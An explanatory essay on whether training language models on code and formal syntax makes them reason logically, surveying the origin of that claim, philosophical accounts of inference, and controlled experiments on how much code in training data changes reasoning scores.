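# Does training on code and formal syntax mean that language models reason logically?

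## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one piece at a time. They learn what tends to come next from enormous collections of text, which include a great deal of source code along with mathematics and other formal writing. Because code obeys strict rules, many people conclude that a model trained on it reasons logically, and some AI developers have publicly said something similar. Whether this is right matters to anyone who relies on a model's argument in a field they can't check, and the answer depends a good deal on what the claim means.

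### Training terms

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, symbols such as brackets) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. In symbols, they minimise

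L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t, θ stands for the parameters, and the sum runs over all positions in the training text. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to whether a conclusion follows from what came before it. A model may still pick up good inference, because good inference sometimes helps to predict text. Whether it does is something to find out by experiment.

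Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fu, 2025) describes the usual order, in which developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses. The model then produces its own answers, and developers use feedback on them to make better answers more likely. This second step is usually a form of reinforcement learning, which means training by reward.

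A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In one of Fu's examples, the question is how many dozen eggs Claire will eat in four weeks if she makes a three-egg omelette every morning. The steps are 3 × 7 = 21 eggs a week, 4 × 21 = 84 eggs in four weeks, and 84 / 12 = 7 dozen. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought.

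This literature uses the word "reasoning" more loosely than a logic class would. Fu applies it to tasks that would make a person think slowly and in steps, including a commonsense question about what a woman with a bucket will do with a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. A model can improve at "reasoning" in that sense without getting better at telling which conclusions follow from which premises.

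### Well-formed and valid

Syntax is the set of rules that determine which strings of symbols are well formed. Semantics determines what those strings mean, such as what a program does when it runs or the conditions under which a sentence in a logic is true. A logic typically also has a deductive system, which serves to record the valid arguments (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Classical Logic*, 2000). An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Validity and Soundness*).

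Here are two arguments that share a first premise. The invalid one comes from *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*.

- If Socrates was a horse, Socrates was warm-blooded. Socrates was a horse. So Socrates was warm-blooded.
- If Socrates was a horse, Socrates was warm-blooded. So Socrates was a horse.

The argument that ends in "warm-blooded" has the form "if P then Q; P; so Q", called modus ponens. It is valid, even though one of its premises is false. The argument that ends in "horse" has the form "if P then Q; Q; so P", called affirming the consequent, and it is invalid.

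In classical logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so accepting it as a premise rules out only that combination. Adding the premise P leaves one possibility, in which both are true, so Q follows. Adding the premise Q instead leaves two possibilities, and P is false in one of them, so P does not follow. For example, it is true that if Socrates is a horse, then he is warm-blooded, but Socrates is warm-blooded without being a horse.

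Every sentence in both arguments is well formed, so a program that checked only the syntax would accept both, as would a reader who had learned only what arguments look like. The same mistake is possible in code. If a program sets `warm_blooded` to true whenever `horse` is true, a programmer who later finds `warm_blooded` set to true can't conclude that `horse` was true, since some other line may have set `warm_blooded`. A programmer could write the instruction correctly and still make that invalid inference.

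### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that language models reason logically because of code may mean one of three things: that a model is software and software is logical, that training on code teaches a model to reason, or that a model must be reasoning when it writes working programs or correct formal proofs.

The argument from software can be rejected without an experiment. A computer running a language model carries out a long series of multiplications and additions correctly, apart from rounding. This guarantees that the output is what the model's parameters produce for the given prompt, but not that it follows from the premises in the prompt. A program that prints "valid" in response to every argument also runs without error, yet it is wrong about every invalid argument. Exact execution can't be enough for logical reasoning, because an untrained model, whose parameters are random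 numbers, performs the same kinds of operation just as exactly and produces gibberish.

The argument from what models write is harder to dismiss, because language models now write long programs that work and proofs that pass a proof checker. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. An accepted proof is valid however it was produced, so its validity is weak evidence about the writer's reasoning. Someone who submitted thousands of careless attempts and kept the one that passed would also have a valid proof. With programs, it is also unclear how much of the work the model did, because the interpreter, the software that executes the code, carries out the steps.

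The remaining claim, about training, is the one most people seem to have in mind, and its history is short enough to trace.

### Where the claim about training came from

The best-known statement of the claim is a post by Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), released in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. A February 2023 repost is titled *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023). They wanted to explain the abilities of GPT-3.5, the family of OpenAI models that ChatGPT came from. By their account, the original GPT-3 of 2020 had no training on code and could not solve multi-step problems with a chain of thought, whereas two models from 2022, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, could. The main differences they saw were training on code and fine-tuning on instructions. An intermediate model, text-davinci-001, had been fine-tuned on instructions but presumably not trained on code, and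 its chains of thought were much worse. They therefore suspected that code was the main cause, and called complex reasoning "likely to be a magical side product of training on code".

The post supports this by noting that Google's PaLM could also use chains of thought and that its training data contained some code (5% in one passage of the post, 8% in another). It also offers the intuition that writing a procedure resembles solving a task step by step, and that object-oriented programming, which builds a program out of separate components, resembles breaking a complex task into simpler ones.

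Fu and colleagues made this claim more cautiously than many who repeated it. They described a correlation, wrote that there was no hard evidence that code was the cause, and called the idea a hypothesis they "tend to believe". They also noted that more than code had changed. The base model for code-davinci-002 was probably not the original GPT-3, since its training data ran to 2021 and it accepted longer prompts, and it might also have been larger. They identified a cleaner comparison, between three models of similar size that differed mainly in code training and instruction tuning, and said that nobody had made it yet.

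The same post later lists reasoning within strict formal systems, such as mathematics or first-order logic, among the things GPT-3.5 could not do. The model could sketch a proof, where a loose step does little harm, but it could not produce a strict derivation, in which every step has to be right. That assessment was of the models of 2022, and what models can produce has changed enormously since. Still, the original conjecture was only that code gave models the ability to solve multi-step problems like the omelette one, and it was about models that the post described as unable to reason formally.

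The qualifications soon disappeared. Eight days after the post came out, Liang (2022), in *Last Week in AI #198*, summarised the news as "Language models learn to reason from code". The academic literature was more cautious. *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?* (2023) cited the better arithmetic of Codex, OpenAI's code-trained model, and said only that code "may" foster reasoning.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, went further in an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg*). He said Meta had not prioritized coding for its Llama 2 model because few people would ask an assistant in WhatsApp programming questions. He then described a "somewhat surprising" result from the previous 18 months, that training on code makes models more rigorous and "helps them reason across a lot of different types of domains". Meta therefore trained Llama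 3 on a lot of code.

Zuckerberg could have known about experiments that outsiders had not seen, so his remark deserves some weight. But he gave no figures for the effect of code, and comparing Llama 3 with Llama 2 can't isolate that effect. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on around 15 trillion tokens, several times as many as Llama 2, so any improvement might come from the code, the larger quantity of text or something else that Meta changed.

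The same difficulty affects nearly every comparison of finished models. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, say that Fu and Khot "speculated", and describe the evidence that code helps with unrelated tasks as anecdotal. Companies often don't disclose what they trained a model on. Where a public pair exists, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, the developers made the code version by training the ordinary one further, so it was trained on more data in total as well as more code. Separating the effects of more code and more data requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures what changes. When Petty and colleagues trained models on controlled mixtures, more code helped with some tasks and hurt others.

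There are also several accounts of why code should help. The popular one is that a program with faulty logic tends to fail, while a false sentence can stay in a book indefinitely, so a model trained on code learns from text that has been partly tested. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons that earlier researchers gave, including code's logical consistency, its building of large structures out of small ones, and its lower ambiguity. Fu and colleagues report a more modest suggestion from Peter Liu of Google Brain. To predict code, a model often has to use information from much earlier in the text, for instance to close a bracket or refer to a distant definition. A model could become very good at this without learning anything about logical validity.

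By 2026 a different link between code and reasoning had become prominent. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* says that code is appealing as training data because it is written to produce a definite, measurable result, which gives researchers a clearer right answer to train towards. If this is the source of the benefit, the improvement is due to the feedback at least as much as to the code, and a model that had only read the same programs might not show it.

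### Stability and sensitivity

Inference means reaching a conclusion from premises because a rule allows the step. A correct answer doesn't show that a model reached it this way, yet researchers most often score final answers. Fu describes this practice as relying on the hypothesis that if the final answer is correct, the intermediate steps cannot be too wrong.

Memorisation is the simplest reason to doubt this. If the omelette question and its solution were in the training data, as may well happen with a published test, a model could produce the answer 7 by recall. Marking the intermediate steps catches lucky guesses and errors that cancel out, but not memorisation, because the model could recall the steps as well.

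The remedy is to change the question and see whether the answer is still right. A stability test changes something logically irrelevant and checks that the model stays correct. If Claire becomes Priya, the answer is still 7, and a model that now gets it wrong was relying on something other than the arithmetic. A sensitivity test changes a premise or a rule and checks that the answer changes as it should. If the omelette takes six eggs, the answer becomes 14, and a model that still answers 7 did not work out its answer from the new premise.

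A model has to pass both the stability test and the sensitivity test. A program that prints "valid" for every input is perfectly stable, and a model that guesses at random will sometimes look sensitive because its answers change often. The tester also has to know which changes are irrelevant, which depends on the semantics of the language. Consistently renaming a variable normally doesn't change a program's behaviour. Changing the indentation doesn't affect what a Java program does, but it can change what a Python program does, so the same edit belongs in a stability test for Java and possibly in a sensitivity test for Python.

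Besides memorising answers, a model might judge arguments by whether their conclusions sound true. In the two arguments about Socrates, swapping the second premise and the conclusion should change the verdict from valid to invalid. But a model could get both verdicts right without grasping the form, by accepting the plausible conclusion (Socrates was warm-blooded) and rejecting the implausible one (Socrates was a horse). A tester therefore also needs valid arguments with implausible conclusions, such as "If Socrates was a horse, he had hooves; he was a horse; so he had hooves", and invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, such as "If Socrates was a man, he was mortal; he was mortal; so he was a man".

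Shortcuts like this have already misled researchers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, a paper from May 2026, reviews work from around 2020 in which transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, seemed to behave as approximate theorem provers. They even handled longer deductions than any in their training. Later studies found that such models often relied on spurious features, which are cues that tend to occur alongside the right answer without being a reason for it.

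Passing a test is evidence of logical reasoning only to the extent that the test rules out other explanations. Changing Claire's name in the problem rules out word-for-word recall and very little else. A single wrong answer is weak evidence against reasoning, because it may be a multiplication slip, which people who reason well also make. Systematic errors are stronger evidence, such as when a model keeps giving the answer to the original question after the premises have changed.

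## Whether learning formal syntax entails reasoning

People often treat the claim about training as if it needed no experiment. Code is logical, the model has learned code, and so the model reasons logically. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Programs are pieces of logical reasoning written in a formal syntax.
2. A model that learns to predict rule-governed text comes to follow the rules.
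3. A model that follows the rules of a programming language learns what programs in that language do.
4. A system that has learned what programs do makes logical inferences.

If all four premises are true, any model that learns a programming language reasons logically. But learning formal syntax entails reasoning only if each premise holds without exception.

### Programs and arguments

An argument consists of statements, which are true or false, while most lines of code are commands. In Python, `if x > 5: y = 1` tells the computer to store 1 in y if x is greater than 5. The logical conditional "if P then Q" is a statement, and it is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". The Python command has no such equivalent, because "if y isn't 1, then x isn't above 5" doesn't tell a computer to do anything. A programmer can reason from a true statement about the line, namely that if x is above 5 before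 it runs, y is 1 afterwards, but that statement doesn't appear in the program.

No number satisfies the equation `x = x + 1`, but in Python the same line is a command that adds 1 to the current value of x and stores the result. Because commands change stored values, swapping two lines can change what a program does, whereas swapping two premises never affects whether an argument is valid.

Code can also be valid Python and still be wrong. The function `def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 1` checks whether dividing n by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so it gives the wrong answer for every whole number. It runs without an error, and a model that learned to write functions like it would have learned Python's syntax even though the functions gave wrong answers.

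The best case for calling programs arguments is the Curry–Howard correspondence. In a typed language, every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and a function of type A → B turns any input of type A into an output of type B. The correspondence treats types as propositions and programs as proofs, so A → B becomes "if A then B", and a function of that type turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying the function to a value of type A gives a value of type B, which is modus ponens. Affirming the consequent has no counterpart, because a programmer can't in general build a value of type A from a function of type A → B and a value of type B.

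Lean checks a proof by checking that a program has the right type, so a file that Lean accepts is a valid argument as well as a program.

Ordinary Python doesn't guarantee that a program corresponds to a valid proof. The standard interpreter stops with an error if a running program tries to add a number to a piece of text, but it doesn't check the types that a programmer declares for a function. Separate type checkers do, but they accept functions that never return, such as `def affirm(f, b): return affirm(f, b)`. A programmer can declare that this function takes a function from A to B and a value of type B, and returns a value of type A. The checker accepts the declaration because the function never returns a value of the wrong type. On the Curry–Howard reading, the function would then be a proof that A follows from "A implies B" and B, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Lean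 avoids this by requiring the functions it uses in proofs to terminate.

Even a Python function that does finish usually proves something trivial. The faulty `is_even` and the corrected version both take a whole number and return "true" or "false", so they have the same type and prove the same proposition, although only one of them works. The premise that programs are pieces of logical reasoning is therefore true of Lean files but not of most of the code people write.

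### Having a rule and following it

Suppose that the training data did consist entirely of valid proofs, along with a statement of every rule they use. It would still be a further step to say that a model trained on them follows the rules. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed why in 1895, with a dialogue about a simple piece of geometry. Achilles starts with two premises and a conclusion:

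- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. They agree that it hasn't yet accepted the conditional C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does as soon as he has written C in his notebook, but it still doesn't accept Z. It says that getting from A, B and C to Z would require another conditional, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It accepts D as well. Achilles warns that logic will now force it to accept Z, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

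Achilles mistakenly tries to supply a missing inference by adding another sentence. C states the rule for inferring Z from A and B, but once he writes it in the notebook, it is just one more premise. However many premises he adds, someone still has to infer Z from them.

Telling a model in a prompt to conclude Q from P and "if P then Q" likewise adds a sentence, and so does putting a logic textbook in its training data. Carroll's regress shows that a model can learn to state a rule such as modus ponens without learning to follow it. However, training also changes the model's parameters, whereas Achilles can only add premises to his notebook, so training might instil the habit of making the inference. The regress doesn't rule this out. If it did, it would also rule out human inference, since people reach conclusions without finishing an infinite list of premises.

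### Symbols and what they mean

A model that habitually follows logical rules might still be handling symbols without understanding them. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that identifies each symbol only by its shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rule book to pass back answers that they can't tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. He thinks the same is true of neural networks, because a gym full of English speakers could do the work of the network's nodes without any of them understanding Chinese. Handling the symbols also doesn't determine what they are about, since Searle could treat the same symbols as moves in a chess game.

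Searle argues that running the right program is not enough, by itself, for thinking. He denies having shown that computers can't think, although people sometimes read his conclusion that broadly.

A reply can draw on another philosopher, John Haugeland, whose *Semantic engines* (1981) describes a formal system as a kind of game, with tokens, a starting position and rules that determine which moves are legal. Peg solitaire is one example and algebra is another. Whether a move is legal doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, but legal moves can still be consistent with that meaning. NPTEL's *Lecture 17-18*, a set of course notes, quotes his motto as "If you take care of syntax, semantics will take care of itself."

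Suppose a program has a single rule, which is to add Y whenever its list contains both X and X > Y. The program compares only the shapes of the symbols. It will never add a falsehood to a list of truths if ">" means "if … then", but it sometimes will if ">" means "or". For example, it would go from "it is Monday" and "it is Monday or it is raining" to "it is raining", which may be false. So Haugeland's motto holds only if the rules preserve truth under the intended interpretation.

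Searle and Haugeland could both be right, since the one-rule program draws valid conclusions without understanding anything. Someone who wants only valid conclusions may not care about the understanding. But neither view supports the argument from code, because both writers use "syntax" to include rules for getting from one string to another. Haugeland separates two games within algebra, one of building well-formed formulas out of letters and signs, and one of deriving new formulas from given ones. If formal syntax means rules for well-formedness, it covers only the first game, and a model could play that perfectly without having learned to derive anything.

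### What program text reveals

A model that learns the syntax of a programming language may not learn its semantics. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model sees only the code, without a compiler, compiled versions or sample inputs and outputs. They then ask it to execute a program and give the result. Bender and Koller consider this an unreasonable demand, because the meaning of a Java program is what it does when it runs, and nothing in the training data shows a program running. They think the same of ordinary language. Millière and Buckner summarise this position in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) as the view that the training lacks the necessary connection between words and the world.

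Bender and Koller acknowledge that the example has a weakness, because real code includes tests. The line `print(7 // 2)` doesn't show what `//` does, but `assert 7 // 2 == 3` largely shows it, since a programmer writes it to check that the two sides are equal. They argue that a learner could use such tests only if its designers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to giving it some of the meaning.

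William Merrill and colleagues studied this question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They let the learner query whether any two expressions are equal within any surrounding code. This gives it more information than ordinary training, which includes only the assertions programmers happened to write. They asked whether the learner could build representations that match if and only if the expressions mean the same thing.

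Whether a learner can work out from assertions alone which expressions have equal values depends on the language. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as `2 + 3` does, assertions are enough, because one answer about a pair of expressions holds in every context. If an expression's value can vary with its surroundings, as the value of `x + 3` varies with x, two expressions may agree in every context the learner has tried and differ in the next one. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some classes of such languages, no algorithm can learn from assertions which expressions are equal. This result is relevant to code because most programming languages have variables.

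The result refutes the idea that program text always reveals what programs do, but it has much weaker implications for any particular model. Even if no method works perfectly for every language in a class, one could still work very well for Python as people write it. Training data also contains comments, error messages and forum posts that show a program next to its output. Whether models have learned what programs do is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from examining their internals.

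### What inference requires

A model that had learned what programs do might still not be inferring anything, since it could have memorised their outputs. Philosophers disagree about what else inference requires, and some require far more than others.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of remembering that it rained last night, knowing that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concluding that they are wet. His "taking condition" says that to infer this, you must take your premises to support your conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The condition is meant to separate inference from cases where one thought merely causes another. It also treats drawing a conclusion as something people do, which fits the practice of holding them responsible for their reasoning.

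The condition that you take the premises to support the conclusion threatens to bring back Carroll's regress. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, asks what you represent when you do this. If you represent something general, that all steps of a certain kind are fine, you have to infer that this step is of that kind. If you represent something specific to this step, you must derive it from general knowledge, since people can make endlessly many new inferences, and deriving it is also an inference. Either way, every inference requires an earlier one.

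Wright would drop the condition. He proposes that you infer a conclusion when you accept the premises and accept the conclusion for the reason that you accept them. You needn't think of the premises as reasons. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, usually without thinking about whether they are good ones. Wright admits that he has no further analysis of what it is to do something for a reason, which is what one would most want explained before applying the proposal to a machine.

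Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, objects that the taking condition excludes too many thinkers. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog hears it and fetches a ball. It seems natural to say that both worked out who is there, but neither has the concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian can reply that nobody holds toddlers responsible for their reasoning. Smithies answers that toddlers act for reasons even though nobody holds them responsible for their actions either.

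In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) distinguish treating premises as supporting a conclusion from representing that they do. A thinker can do the first without the second. A test can look for such treatment in what the thinker does with the premises, but it is hard to see what test would reveal a representation of support in the sense Boghossian needs.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out an account of inference by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum that is of intermediate strength. On this account, a transition between two mental states is an inference if the states have a sentence-like structure, the system has a built-in rule that applies because of that structure, and nothing else causes the transition. The rule has to apply regardless of subject matter, as modus ponens does to both horses and triangles, but it doesn't have to be a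 good rule. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a mind with affirming the consequent built in would still be making inferences, though bad ones. Logical reasoning therefore takes more than inference, since the rules also have to be valid.

Cameron Buckner's account is much less demanding. Gottlieb and colleagues retell one of his examples, about lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can kick them, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees a giraffe in the sand judges that the situation is like those earlier ones and acts on that judgment. Buckner counts this as inference, although it depends on similarity and involves no formal rule. A language model might well meet this standard, but someone who says that models reason *logically* because of code is surely claiming more than this.

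### Applying the accounts to language models

On Boghossian's account, the case that language models reason is weak. Millière and Buckner note that it is controversial whether models have beliefs or intentions, and that if they have neither, they can't satisfy accounts of this kind. Whether models reason on the less demanding accounts is an open question, and recent papers take both sides.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think, they do so only by association. They test for association by asking what can change the transition from one thought to another. Someone who vomited after eating poisoned lutefisk will feel sick at its smell, even after learning that the poison was to blame. Reasons don't break the association, but it can be broken by extinction, in which the two things repeatedly fail to occur together, or by counterconditioning, in which one of them acquires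 the opposite value. They think training works in just these ways. If a model always follows "sleep" with "furiously", further training on Wikipedia will weaken the link. If a model calls questions stupid, low ratings from people will make it do so less often.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the objection that one can give a model reasons by typing them. They argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its parameters, which stay fixed during a chat. The model therefore can't acquire a new belief from the prompt, and a thinker can't act for a reason that it doesn't believe.

 

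The argument that models don't reason because their parameters are fixed is weak. Wright points out that people infer from suppositions as well as beliefs, including suppositions they think are false and want to refute. A premise in a prompt could serve as a supposition without permanently changing the model. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves grant that picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning. A sensitivity test is directly relevant here because it changes a premise in the prompt.

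Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects on different grounds. He describes a model as a function that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. If the model reasoned, changing the text in a way that preserves its logic would change these probabilities only slightly, and a continuation that follows from the text by a rule such as modus ponens would have a probability close to 1. Training fits the model to its data and does not optimize for either property, so in Højer's view any logic in the output reflects the logic in the data.

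He is right that training doesn't guarantee reasoning, so learning formal syntax doesn't entail it. But describing a model as a function from texts to probabilities doesn't rule out that it reasons, because the same description fits a theorem prover that prints its proofs one symbol at a time. The requirement about rules is also too strict. From P, "if P then Q" and "if P then R", both Q and R follow by modus ponens, but no model can give each of them a probability close to 1 as the next statement.

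*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about inference to the best explanation. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and settle on the battery. Floridi and colleagues say that the model is reproducing the form of the many explanations in its training text. That is plausible for such a common question, but as a general argument it assumes that an answer accounted for by training on human explanations can't also be the result of reasoning.

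Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, question the assumption that predicting text and reasoning logically are competing explanations of what a model does. Two explanations compete only if accepting one means rejecting the other. Filling the blank in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ___" is both a prediction task and a logical one, and a model might get better at the prediction by learning the logic. A model could complete this familiar sentence from memory, but the point also holds for unfamiliar ones. Millière and Buckner call the opposite view, that predicting text is all a model does because developers trained it to predict text, the "redescription fallacy".

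Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, goes further and argues that models do draw inferences across a wide range of subjects. He says they can't be copying whole exchanges, because there isn't enough text in the world. He attributes this ability to ordinary language, which leaves out most of the detail in a situation and keeps what people care about. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, almost as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. If he is right, models reason, and training on code may have contributed little to that ability.

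Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret mistakes. Philosophers borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion. A system can perform well without being competent. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, perhaps because the tutor reuses questions. A competent system can also perform badly. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word in chunks of several letters, a problem that has more to do with how they take in the word than with their ability to count.

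A harder case is the riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother has just died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. People who make this mistake can still reason, so perhaps the models can too.

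This defence is fair up to a point, but anyone can use it to explain away any failure. It deserves weight when the defender identifies what interfered and predicts when the mistake will disappear. If the chunks cause the miscounting, for example, a model should do better when the letters are spaced out. Without such a prediction, repeated failure on simple variations is evidence that the competence is missing.

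Learning formal syntax therefore doesn't entail reasoning. Most code isn't argument, a model can have a rule without following it, program text doesn't always show what programs do, and knowing what they do isn't the same as making inferences. These reasons don't show that models can't reason, because a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it fails. A model might have learned to reason from code anyway, from ordinary language, or from later training by reward. Finding out what code contributes requires training models with it and without it.

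## Measuring what code in the training data does to reasoning

The obvious experiment is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes code, and give both the same tests. The models should have the same number of parameters, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same training settings. Ideally the experimenter trains several copies of each, because training starts from random parameters and even copies trained on identical data get slightly different scores.

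Measuring the effect of code in the training data is expensive, so the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. Researchers also can't hold everything else equal, because a model that trains on code must either train on less other text or train for longer.

### Replacing text and adding code

Petty and colleagues call an experiment "competitive" if it replaces some of the training text with code and "additive" if it adds code and keeps all the text. Suppose the baseline model trains on 100 billion tokens of text, and the experimenter has 25 billion tokens of code to test. The scores below are invented.

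| Model | Text (billion tokens) | Code (billion tokens) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Code replaces text (competitive) | 75 | 25 | 100 | 48 |
| Code added (additive) | 100 | 25 | 125 | 53 |
| Text added (control) | 125 | 0 | 125 | 55 |

In the competitive comparison, where code replaced a quarter of the text, the model with code scored 48 and the baseline scored 50. The code was less useful than the text it replaced, but it didn't necessarily do any harm, since losing that text could have lowered the score.

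In the additive comparison, the model with code scores 53 against 50, so it benefited from the code, the longer training or both. To help separate these, a control model is trained on an extra 25 billion tokens of text instead of code. It scores 55, so in this example code is useful, but less useful than the same amount of extra text. Someone who ran only the competitive comparison might conclude that code damages reasoning.

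If the model with added code scored below 50 and the model with added text did not, that would be evidence that the code actually did harm, because the model with added code would have done worse than the baseline despite being trained on all the same text.

### Early experiments

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) made one of the first attempts to measure how training on code affects reasoning. They trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python code, and compared it with PanGu, an existing family of text-only models. Their model beat the PanGu model of the same size on all six of their main tests. It scored 36.1% against 32.2% on analogies, 28.7% against 27.0% on questions from China's judicial exam, and 46.1% against 45.9% on science questions. It also beat a PanGu model with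 13 billion parameters on five of the six tests.

One of the six was a logic test, and training on code raised the score on it from 36.36% to 40.90%. Every logic score Ma and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/22, so the test apparently had 22 questions and the model trained on code got one more right.

The two models are also poorly matched. Petty and colleagues point out that the text-only model trained on about 26.5 billion tokens and the model with code on about 42 billion, and that the two differed in some details of architecture and training. This is an additive experiment without the control (see the table), so longer training could explain some or all of the gain.

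Ma and colleagues also found that, when given a chain of thought, the model trained with code did slightly better than the one trained without it, scoring 70.3% against 68.8% on the science questions. But they put the worked steps in the prompt, so the result measures how well a model uses someone else's reasoning.

Training on code lowered some scores. On a reading test in which the model extracts an answer from a passage, a measure of overlap with the correct answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7. Scores also fell on two tests of natural language inference, from 41.7% to 40.5% and from 45.1% to 43.5%. In these tests, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ma and colleagues group them with tasks that are "less demanding on reasoning", although they seem closer to deduction than a science quiz is. The declines on the inference tests are weak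 evidence, because the models did little better than guessing, which would get about a third right.

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek ran a better-controlled experiment while developing its DeepSeekMath models. It trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, then trained both on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the omelette question, the copy that started with code scored 21.9% and the other scored 19.1%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, they scored 15.3% and 14.4%. Since both copies trained on the same number of tokens, code was a somewhat better preparation for mathematics than general text.

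DeepSeek got a different result when it mixed the code and the mathematics. A model trained on the mixture scored 17.6% on GSM8K and 12.1% on MATH, while one trained on the mathematics alone scored 20.5% and 13.1%. The code was added to the same 150 billion tokens of mathematics, so the lower scores can't be due to missing mathematics. This is some evidence that code can interfere with learning other things. DeepSeek guessed that such a small model couldn't absorb both at once, which would make the problem less relevant to large models.

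The order of the training data seems to matter as well as the amount of code. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, found something similar with formal data other than code. A short warm-up on abstract, algorithmically generated data, using as little as 1% of the training tokens, made models better at questions that require chaining several facts. Mixing the same data into the training text was far less effective.

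### Varying the amount of code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere. In their simplest experiment, models with 470 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 100% were code. The average score on 11 "natural language reasoning" benchmarks (standard tests) was highest with 25% code, at 3.4% above the text-only model. It was largely maintained up to 75% code, but with only code it was 18.3% below the text-only model. Scores on factual questions fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%, probably because the total amount of data was fixed and the code replaced text that contained the facts.

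The paper's best-known figure is an 8.2% improvement in reasoning from training in stages. One model trained first on an even mixture of code and text, then on data that was 90% text. It scored 53.0, while a text-only model trained on the same total of 400 billion tokens scored 49.0. The 8.2% is relative to the text-only score, and the absolute gain is 4 points.

Most of that gap disappeared after a "cooldown", a short period of training on higher-quality data that developers often use to finish pretraining. This one used 40 billion tokens, 8 billion of them code. Afterwards, the model that had started on the mixture scored 54.9, the one that had started on text alone scored 54.1, and a third that had started on code alone scored 52.1.

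By that point the "text-only" model had also seen some code, so perhaps a little code late in training is enough. The cooldown also included mathematics and examples of following instructions, which could have helped it catch up. Aryabumi and colleagues tested the cooldown with and without code on the model that had started on the mixture. Its reasoning score rose by 3.6% with code and didn't rise without it, so code probably did contribute something, at least in models of this size.

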